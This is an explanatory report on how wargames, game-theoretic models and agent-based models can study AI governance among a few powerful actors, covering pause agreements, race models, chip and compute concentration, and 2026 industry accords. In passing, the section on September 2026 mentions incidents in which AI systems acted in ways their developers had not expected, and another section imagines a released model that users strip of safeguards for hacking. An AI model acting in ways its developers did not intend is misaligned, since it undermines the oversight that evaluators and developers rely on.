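# Wargames and game-theoretic models for studying AI governance among a few powerful actors

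## What wargames, game-theoretic models and agent-based models are

Wargames, game-theoretic models and agent-based models are methods for studying outcomes that no single actor controls. In a wargame, people play governments, firms or other actors, make decisions in turn and deal with the consequences. A game-theoretic model describes players, moves, information and payoffs mathematically, and the researcher solves it for equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. An agent-based model simulates many actors who follow set rules, and the researcher runs it on a computer to see what pattern their behavior produces.

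These methods are older than the debate about governing AI. They suit it because a handful of governments and companies may settle the rules for advanced AI, and each will choose partly by guessing what the others will do.

A hypothetical case shows how the methods differ. Two governments and three AI developers have signed an agreement to pause training models more capable than the ones they already have. Six months later, each party has to decide whether to keep the pause or quietly resume training. No party can monitor all of the others' data centres.

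### One agreement, three methods

To study the pause with a wargame, the researcher writes a scenario (the date, the text of the agreement, what each party knows and wants) and recruits people to play the five signatories. The teams talk among themselves and hand in their moves. For example, one government might demand an inspection while a developer starts a training run under another name. Somebody then has to decide whether the inspectors find the training run. This step, called adjudication, determines what follows from the players' moves, using rules, dice, a model or an umpire's judgement. The teams then receive the new situation and begin the next turn.

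One run (a complete play) of a wargame produces an account of what happened and why, such as who broke the pause first, what that team believed about the others, and which argument prevailed. A second run with different people may end differently.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) defines a wargame as a reality-based decision-making game for one or more human players. The definition includes games that are not about war, such as exercises on disaster response or a technology problem, and does not require an adversary. The paper also distinguishes quantitative wargames, where players pick from a fixed set of moves and the rules determine the results, from qualitative ones, where players describe in their own words what they would do. Most tabletop exercises, which are short, discussion-based wargames built around a scenario, are qualitative.

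A game theorist can study the same pause without recruiting participants. The researcher specifies who the players are, which moves each can make, what each knows when it moves, and how much each values every possible outcome. The researcher then calculates the players' decisions, assuming that each picks whatever serves it best given what it expects the others to do. The result is a conditional statement, such as "if a secret head start is worth more than a certain amount, nobody keeps the pause". Anyone can check the derivation, but doing so doesn't confirm the values the researcher assumed.

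Such models are usually much simpler than the situation they describe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, reduces the AI race to two countries and assumes that governments guide what their companies do. That would be a serious omission in a model of the pause, where one of the three developers, rather than a government, might want to leave.

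An agent-based model needs decision rules for its actors and is most useful when there are many of them. The economic-modelling organisation EcoMod describes the basic concept as autonomous agents who interact in a shared environment and produce an aggregate, emergent outcome. For the pause, the researcher might leave the five signatories in the background and simulate ten thousand engineers, each with a rule like "move to a laboratory outside the agreement once a fifth of your colleagues have gone". The computer applies the rules step by step, and over many runs the researcher learns when a few departures stop there and when they lead to mass departures.

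No engineer in that simulation has to outguess a particular rival. The outcome is mass behaviour, the combined result of many actors, none of whom can noticeably change it alone. The five signatories, by contrast, face strategic interaction, because the best choice for each depends on what it expects identifiable others to do. Wargames and game-theoretic models are both made for strategic interaction. The shared word "game" can be confusing, because in game theory it means the mathematical description itself, and usually nobody plays it.

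### Payoffs, equilibria and two kinds of agreement

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A government's payoff might combine military security, economic growth and the chance of a catastrophe. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices that are all best responses to one another. No player can gain by changing its own choice alone, even if all the players dislike the outcome.

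Suppose the pause depends on two countries, each with two possible moves. A country can accelerate (speed up at the cost of safety) or restrain (keep to the safer pace).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by accelerating, whatever the other does. Accelerating gives it a lead if its rival restrains and keeps it from falling behind if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and end up worse off than if both had restrained. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they betray each other.

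In a coordination game, each country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, because a lead is not worth the danger. If the rival accelerates, it prefers to accelerate too. The game has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate, and each country prefers the first.

The two games call for different pause agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement fails even if each government is certain that the other will honour it, because that is exactly when cheating wins a lead. The drafters have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties or with continuing cooperation that a cheat would forfeit. In a coordination game, they mainly have to give each side confidence that the other is keeping the pause, because each will keep it as long as it believes the other is too. A rumour about a hidden data centre could therefore end the agreement,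 unless a credible inspection restored confidence. Inspections are also useful in a prisoner's dilemma, but they do little there unless a penalty follows what the inspectors find.

Abraham and colleagues model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Each country can either accelerate or show restraint, which they call "Baseline". In their model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating while the rival shows restraint is larger than the harm a riskier AGI would do to both countries. If the harm is larger, the race is a coordination game. So much of the disagreement over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about how governments weigh the gain against the danger, and the model takes that weighing as given.

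Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model even when both governments think that the danger outweighs the prize. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries face the full danger as soon as either one accelerates, so a country cannot reduce the danger by holding back when its rival accelerates. They list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If a second accelerating country added enough danger, a country's best response could be to hold back even after its rival had broken the pause.

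### Origins at RAND

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and another mathematician, Albert Tucker, later named it. RAND was then working largely for the US Air Force. A few years later, its staff were also playing two rival versions of a wargame about the Cold War, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history that draws on RAND's archives, describes how differently the two versions worked.

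The mathematicians built their game first. Over two weeks, the players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. They traded, formed alliances, sponsored subversion and went to war under fixed rules. A table gave the effects of a hydrogen-bomb attack. Under one set of conditions, the target lost half of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described the human player as something like an "analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and produces strategic decisions. He hoped that such a game could eventually predict the consequences of an American strategy.

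RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and designed a game with no fixed list of moves. Specialists on each region played the American, Soviet and Western European governments. They submitted their moves in secret to referees, who could leak part of a move to the other side or pass on false information. A committee called "Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines, technical breakthroughs and the deaths of important people.

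The social scientists played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The early rounds took a few days each. Thirteen people, including three senior foreign service officers from the State Department, spent a month on the last one almost full time.

In one play of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a fictional Middle East, then occupied both countries. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this restraint to the game's realism, which made the players feel the weight of their decisions. The players' recollections support this explanation, and it may well be right, but the two games also differed in their rules, secrecy and players, and a handful of plays cannot show which difference mattered. The article acknowledges that nobody knows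 for certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily, and that the social scientists' players might have held back out of self-interest.

The social scientists' format spread beyond RAND. The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield took it up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked on it with the economist Thomas Schelling between 1958 and 1971. The Pentagon then adopted their approach, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Wargaming Lab*.

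Schelling's work connects all three methods. The announcement of his 2005 Nobel Prize, as quoted by Indiana University, credits his game theory with showing that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options. For example, a government that placed its AI chips in foreign custody could no longer cheat quickly, so its promise to pause would be easier to believe. Schelling also defended crisis games, which are wargames about a fast-moving confrontation, in a written debate with two colleagues that circulated within RAND in 1964. One of the colleagues thought the debate still relevant enough to republish as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, which he worked out with coins and graph paper, was one of the earliest agent-based models in concept.

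### Exploring, estimating and training

People run these exercises for different reasons, which they often leave unstated. They may want to explore possibilities by finding moves, misreadings and consequences that nobody had thought of, to estimate what the real actors would do, or to train the participants. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959), by two of the social scientists behind the RAND game, claimed benefits of roughly these kinds: the game educated players, tested strategies before they were tried in reality, and pointed to problems for further research.

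The case for wargames over solitary analysis is strongest when the aim is exploration. Schelling argued that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him. An opposing player can do one of them. For this purpose, the organiser of a game about the pause wants inventive players, loose rules and an umpire who tolerates strange moves. If a developer in the game offers to sell its idle computing power to the rival government, and no one had considered that, a single run has been useful, though it doesn't show how likely such an offer is.

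Estimating requires nearly the opposite design. The players should resemble the people who would make the real decisions, the scenario and adjudication should stay the same across runs, and the runs should be numerous enough to distinguish a tendency from chance. A game-theoretic model can contribute to an estimate only to the extent that its payoffs match what the actors value. The RAND model of the AGI race is better read as exploration, because it gives the condition under which mutual restraint would be stable but doesn't measure whether that condition holds.

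A trainer who wants officials to practise handling a collapsing agreement needs a scenario in which the agreement collapses. If ten such exercises all end in collapse, the results show only how the trainer wrote the scenario, not how likely a real agreement is to collapse.

The instructions given to players can determine what a game is for. Schelling pointed out in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* that players may act as they believe their country would act, or as they believe it ought to act in its own interest. Social scientists at RAND used both instructions in the same game. The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their governments would do, while the American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best, regardless of domestic politics. This let the designers test American strategies against plausible foreign reactions, but the American team's moves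 were therefore not an estimate of what the US government would have done.

The standard complaint against free-form games is that they are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. Shubik and Brewer (1971) discussed this complaint in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* and proposed a compromise in which one person plays against a computer under partly fixed rules. Lack of replication is a serious flaw when a game is meant to produce an estimate, but it matters little when the purpose is to discover an overlooked move or give a minister some practice.

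Training players can also interfere with using a game to estimate how people would behave. W. P. Davison, who watched the social scientists' game at RAND, noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticised, and that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. That is a good result for training, but a researcher who wants to know how newcomers to a crisis behave would have to find new players.

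## Deciding whether a few actors determine the outcome

Wargames and game-theoretic models are worth using only if a few actors determine the outcome. One test is to imagine removing a single actor and ask how much the others would change their choices. Anthropic and Google would have to rethink their plans if OpenAI closed, but nobody else would do anything differently if one of OpenAI's subscribers cancelled.

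### The removal test in a market

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model of competition that puts numbers on this test. N identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price falls in a straight line as total output rises, so $P = a - bQ$, where $Q$ is total output and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each unit costs $c$ to make. If a firm expects its rivals to produce $R$ between them, it earns $(a - b(q+R) - c)q$ by producing $q$. Its profit is highest at

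$$q = \frac{a - c - bR}{2b}$$

This is the firm's best response. The more it expects its rivals to produce, the less it produces itself. In equilibrium all the firms produce the same amount, so $R = (N-1)q$, and each firm produces

$$q = \frac{a - c}{b(N+1)}$$

If one firm leaves, each remaining firm produces $(a-c)/(bN)$. This is $(N+1)/N$ times its old output, so its output rises by a fraction $1/N$.

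| Firms before the exit | Rise in each other firm's output | Part of the lost output that the others replace | Fall in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |

When one of two firms leaves a market, the remaining firm changes its plans drastically, but in a market of a hundred, each remaining firm could ignore the exit and lose almost nothing. The replacement column shows that the more rivals a firm has, the more of its lost output they together make up, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow an industry by stopping alone.

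Real firms differ in size. If their costs differ, each remaining firm expands by the departing firm's output divided by N, the number of firms before the exit. For example, if five firms produce 40, 25, 15, 15 and 5 units and the largest leaves, each of the others adds 8 units, a 53 percent rise for a firm that was making 15. If the smallest leaves instead, each adds only one unit. Removing actors from the model one at a time is therefore a better test than counting them.

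AI developers don't compete exactly like the firms in Cournot's market, where one firm's exit always makes the others produce more. In a coordination game, one country's restraint leads the other to hold back too. The removal test gives a sense of how large the response is, but working out its direction requires a game-theoretic model or a wargame.

Removing actors one at a time can also hide the influence of actors that can substitute for each other. If two developers are close to the same dangerous capability, removing either one changes little because the other still reaches it, but removing both would change a great deal. The researcher should therefore also try removing pairs, and groups that act together.

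Finally, for an interaction to be strategic, the actors must choose with one another in mind as well as have a large influence. An earthquake in Taiwan would upset every AI developer's plans, but it wouldn't be a strategic actor because it doesn't respond to what developers do or are expected to do.

### How concentrated AI development is

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66 percent of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging that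 year, by Epoch AI's estimate.

A more common figure for TSMC is its share of all contract chipmaking, which reached 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. That market includes chips for phones and other electronics, so the figure understates TSMC's dominance in making AI chips.

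Ownership of finished chips is less concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five leading developers in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

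| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put world capacity at 17.1 million. The two counts may differ in date or method, but a rough comparison suggests the five developers used a little over a third of world capacity. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the top laboratories, although the laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

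The hardware gap between countries is very large. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, but the gap between the two countries' leading models is much smaller. In March 2026, the leading American model scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models, and the leading Chinese model scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The article's description of the lead as less than three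 percentage points means little, because this kind of rating has no natural zero.

These figures help with the removal test but aren't enough to decide it. ASML trains no frontier models, yet if it disappeared, every developer's plans would change within a few years. OpenAI uses the most chips but owns very few of them. If it closed, Microsoft, Oracle and its other suppliers would have a vast amount of computing power to rent out, and Anthropic would probably want some of it. SpaceXAI is the smallest of the five developers, but its parent company, SpaceX, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, so removing the whole company would matter more than removing the laboratory alone.

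A researcher should include China in the game if American leaders act on the belief that it is close behind, even if its chip supply alone might suggest leaving it out. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller says that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a rival's AI, whatever its real state. So when testing whether an actor matters, the researcher should remove it from the others' beliefs as well as from the world. If American officials stopped believing that a Chinese laboratory could overtake theirs, one of the main arguments against slowing down would lose its force.

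### September 2026 and after

The events of September 2026 are good evidence that the leading developers take one another into account when making decisions. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, he wanted the companies to adopt shared safety standards and give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and countries to agree on how fast AI should advance. Sam Altman replied publicly that OpenAI would have such evaluators too, which is a much smaller commitment than slowing down. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay.

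On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The first five companies are behind the developers in the table above, and Nvidia designs most of their chips. The signatories promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The United States and China also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

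Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers hadn't expected. The companies may have been responding to each other, but two companies under the same public pressure might make similar promises even if neither cared what the other did.

An episode in November is harder to explain that way. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing the causes of the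 speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons apply only if competitors would read the report and act on it.

The finding doesn't prove that Amodei's proposal failed, since he made it while METR's assessment was already under way. But there is little sign so far of a general slowdown. Anthropic released a new small model on 7 October, and OpenAI had released two more models by late November, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*.

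Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a laboratory should evaluate it. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising its contracts with evaluators.

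*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote in response to Amodei's proposal, models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so whether a firm should slow down depends on whether it expects its rival to do so.

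In their model, pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. OpenAI has since published figures on how its models have improved during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and has called on others to do the same as a way of monitoring the pace. If the others agreed and reported honestly, a secret sprint would be harder.

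Critics of the September agreement called it a cartel. The charge is plausible because, when each firm's restraint makes a noticeable difference, a few firms could coordinate to protect their profits as well as to slow a dangerous technology.

### The case that many actors matter

The best argument against concentrating on the leaders is that others copy what they do within months. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that these models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap on its capability index is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On this view, the leaders decide only when a capability first appears, and a year-long pause among five companies would give open-weight developers ample time to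 overtake them.

This is a serious objection to any model of a long pause that includes only the current leaders. But we can't tell from a four-month lag behind a moving leader how fast the followers would advance if the leader stopped. Some of them may rely on methods that the leaders have already shown to work, or train on the output of the leaders' models. They also need a lot of computing power to get near the frontier, so there may be few enough of them to include as players. No game can include every user of a released open-weight model as a separate player, though.

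Governments have a similar problem with hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. How well the restrictions work depends partly on resellers and shippers whom the US government may not be able to identify.

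Employees can also constrain the leaders. Amodei published his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned about the dangers of the technology, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Most individual employees would fail the removal test because the company could replace them, but a few well-known researchers might pass it. A group of a hundred employees who resigned in the same week would also pass.

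Customers have even less influence individually, but perhaps more in total. OpenAI serves about a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that answering their requests took roughly half of its computing power in 2025, so together they greatly affect how much is left for research. Voters are in a similar position, since an official may fear losing an election over AI without fearing any particular voter.

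Some smaller states control things that nobody else can supply. The Netherlands can restrict exports of ASML's machines, and Taiwan and South Korea host much of the world's chip and memory production. Under the removal test, the Netherlands would count as a player for a question about chip supply, even though it has no leading AI developer. A country with neither chips nor a large market usually would not count unless it acted in a bloc. This weakens the case for modeling only the United States and China, but not the case for modeling a few actors.

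### Governments and firms as coalitions

Even if only a few governments and firms matter, none of them is a single decision-maker. The political scientist Graham Allison made this argument in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, which compares three ways of explaining what a government does. The first and most common treats the government as a rational actor that picks the best means to its goals. The second treats its behaviour as the result of large organisations following their routines. For example, Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. The third, bureaucratic politics, treats a decision as the result of bargaining between officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of power, and none of them might have chosen that result alone.

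American AI policy in 2026 is hard to explain as the work of one actor with stable preferences. In June, the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release. By the end of September, he was praising the companies for policing themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the other direction, even though concern about safety had grown since June. In October, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy across the government and report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days. A modeller who gave "the United States" a single payoff would have to decide whether to base it on the June order or the September accord.

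Firms are divided too. Google has to allocate its chips among Google DeepMind, its other products and outside customers, including DeepMind's rival Anthropic. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges widely, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, partly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. A wargame or model that treats Google as a single player trying only to win the AI race would leave out the part of the company that earns money by renting chips to a competitor.

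A researcher can also apply the removal test inside each actor to decide whether to represent its parts separately. If removing Google's cloud business would change how Google responds to a proposed pause, the cloud business and the rest of the company should appear separately, either as two players or as people with different instructions on the same team. If removing it would make no difference, a single player is a reasonable simplification. Outsiders often can't tell which is the case, and insiders may not say.

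### Why the answer depends on the question

The removal test works better on a narrow question with a time limit than on a question about "the future of AI", which has no manageable list of actors because AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. It found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI has uses throughout the economy, but accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses. Critics of the nuclear comparison also point to the large role of non-state actors in AI research.

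A wargame or a game-theoretic model suits the question of whether the leading developers will keep an agreement not to train more capable models for the next six months. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and if any one of them left the agreement, the others could change what they do. The players should include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, the American and Chinese governments, and perhaps the strongest Chinese laboratories. If the agreement were to last three years, the researcher would have to add the open-weight developers, who might catch up in that time.

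Suppose one of those developers releases a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, and we want to predict how many people will be using it for that purpose a year later. Millions may download it, and removing any one of them would barely change the others' choices. The number depends on how quickly people hear about the model, whether they can remove its safeguards, and whether they copy acquaintances who have already done so. An agent-based model suits this question better, because it can simulate the spread without treating each user as a strategist.

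One developer, however, decided to release the model. Before the release, a government or a rival could have tried to dissuade that developer. Now nobody can recall the copies, and the outcome depends on what large numbers of people do with them.

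## How agent-based models of mass behaviour differ, and when to use them

Agent-based models are useful when many small decisions produce an outcome that nobody involved intends. Schelling's segregation model, the best-known example, is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A pattern nobody chose

The researcher scatters red and blue counters over a large grid, leaving some squares empty. Each counter represents a household, and its neighbours are the households on the eight squares around it. A household is content if at least a third of its neighbours share its colour. The researcher goes through the households one at a time, moving each discontented one to an empty square where it would be content, and repeats the process until no household wants to move.

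A red household with eight neighbours, three of them red, stays because 37.5 percent is enough. If one of the red neighbours leaves, only two of the remaining seven are red (29 percent), so the household leaves too. Its remaining red neighbours now have one fewer red neighbour each, and some of them may follow. Its arrival elsewhere can also make a blue household leave. A blue household that had two blue neighbours out of six now has two out of seven, which is too few.

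These chains of moves sort the grid into red and blue areas. In common computer versions, households that want only 30 percent of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70 percent on average, even though all of them would have been content in a mixed area. Stronger preferences don't always produce more segregation. Households that insist on a very large majority of similar neighbours may never find an acceptable square, so they keep moving and the grid can stay mixed.

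Schelling's model shows that mild preferences for similar neighbours are enough to segregate a city. Discriminatory laws, landlords and lenders can produce the same pattern, so the model doesn't show that these preferences segregated any real city.

### What the researcher has to specify

Every agent-based model needs agents, rules, contacts, a way of updating and a measured output. The table gives these for Schelling's model and for a hypothetical model of the spread of an open-weight hacking tool like the one in the earlier example.

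| | Segregation | Spread of a hacking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Households of two colours | People who differ in skill and in willingness to break the law |
| Rules | Move if fewer than a third of your neighbours share your colour | Try the tool once three acquaintances have used it successfully |
| Contacts | The eight surrounding squares | Friends and members of the same online forums |
| Updating | One household at a time | Everyone once a day, in random order |
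| Measured output | Average share of like neighbours | Number of people using the tool for break-ins after a year |

Who knows whom can matter as much as the rules people follow. Suppose one person in a thousand already uses the hacking tool and everybody has 50 acquaintances. If the users are scattered at random, only about one person in 50,000 knows three of them, so the tool barely spreads. If they all belong to a few forums, many of the other members will know three of them, and the tool can take hold there first.

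Whether agents update simultaneously or in turn can change a model's result. For example, two agents with different opinions who each copy the other will swap opinions forever if they update at the same time, but will agree after one step if one updates first.

### Adapting to the past and anticipating the future

The agents in these models respond to what has already happened, whereas the players in a game-theoretic model or a wargame also respond to what they expect to happen, including what the other players will do.

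Suppose a government announces that it will fine developers who skip safety tests, starting next year. Skipping the tests earns a developer 10 a year, running them earns 8, and the fine will be 5. Agents who copy past success ignore the announcement, and more of them skip the tests for the rest of this year because skipping still earns more. They start running the tests only once the fine takes effect and reduces the earnings from skipping to 5.

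A developer that sees a deadline coming might change its practices now, particularly if it needs a year to build a testing team. If it could switch overnight, it might instead rush out its riskiest products before the deadline. A model in which agents just copy one another would not capture either response.

A strategic player also thinks about how the rule will change what others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which a regulator announces minimum safety levels, then a developer of general-purpose AI invests, and then specialists who adapt the technology invest. A rule aimed only at the specialists can change what the developer does, because the developer can anticipate how they will respond.

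The methods overlap, because agents in an agent-based model can also anticipate events. A programmer can give them a forecasting rule, such as "assume that announced fines will be imposed", or use language models as agents that read the announcement. But if the agents also have to forecast one another's forecasts, the researcher faces the problem that game theory was designed to solve.

### Evolutionary models of the AI race

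Evolutionary game models are a case in between. They have the players, moves and payoffs of game theory, but the players copy others who do better instead of calculating a best response. In the usual version, an actor compares its payoff with that of another actor picked at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is how much more the other actor earns and $\beta$ is how strongly payoffs influence copying. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a difference of 2, the probability is 0.73. If the other actor earns 2 less, the probability is still 0.27, so actors sometimes copy a mistake. At $\beta = 0$ every comparison is a coin toss. Actors also try a strategy at random now and then, so a strategy that has died out can return.

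*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to a population of 100 AI developers who race in pairs. Each race has a fixed amount of development work, small earnings along the way and a large prize at the end. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer saves that cost and moves at a higher speed $s$, but with probability $p$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, meaning it starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

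In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the earnings along the way. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish $s$ times as fast, and since Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, this counts as earning $s$ times as much. Developers as a group therefore do better if they are all safe when $1 > s(1-p)$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Count half the prize at safe speed as 1. A safe developer earns 1 against a safe opponent and practically nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns $2s(1-p)$ against a safe opponent and $s(1-p)$ against an unsafe one. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, safety pays better when $1 > 3s(1-p)$, or

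$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe development spreads through copying, even though all developers would earn more if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this range. Below 33 percent, they consider unsafe development better overall and warn that regulation would do harm.

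That warning depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also tried versions in which a disaster hurts the rival developer, but no version includes a payoff for bystanders. A regulator who cared about the public would be unlikely to accept a 30 percent chance of disaster because the developers came out ahead on average.

Han and colleagues conclude that in a long race, where the prize is too distant to matter much, developers may be too cautious and governments may need to encourage risk-taking. With their usual parameter values and no chance of detection, conditionally safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk of disaster exceeds 25 percent, but developers as a group earn more from unsafe development as long as the risk is below 50 percent.

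This gap arises because the payoffs, questionably, assign the risk of disaster only to developers that are always unsafe. A conditionally safe developer bears none of that risk, even after it switches to unsafe moves in response to its opponent. If it bore the same risk, its threshold would rise to 50 percent and the gap would close.

### Three developers instead of a hundred

We should be careful about applying these results to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Han and colleagues also analysed races with more than two developers, but still drew the racers from a population of 100 who copy one another. For a short race with $N$ developers, copying favours safety when

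$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

The same payoffs also have ordinary equilibria. If all $N$ developers are safe, each gets $1/N$ of the prize. A developer that switched to being unsafe would get all of it, $s$ times as fast, if it avoided disaster. So no developer gains by switching if $1/N > s(1-p)$. The table gives the disaster risk $p$ above which each condition holds when $s = 1.5$.

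| Developers in the race | All earn more if all are safe | All being safe is an equilibrium | Copying favours safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |

Suppose three developers face a disaster risk of 83 percent. In a large population facing the same risk, copying would lead developers to choose unsafe development. But if the three are all safe and each trusts the others to remain so, none has a reason to change. The same is true if all three are unsafe, because a lone safe developer would never win the prize. This is a coordination game, in which a credible inspection could determine which of the two outcomes the developers reach. The copying model leaves out this possibility because its developers cannot make promises or form expectations about one another.

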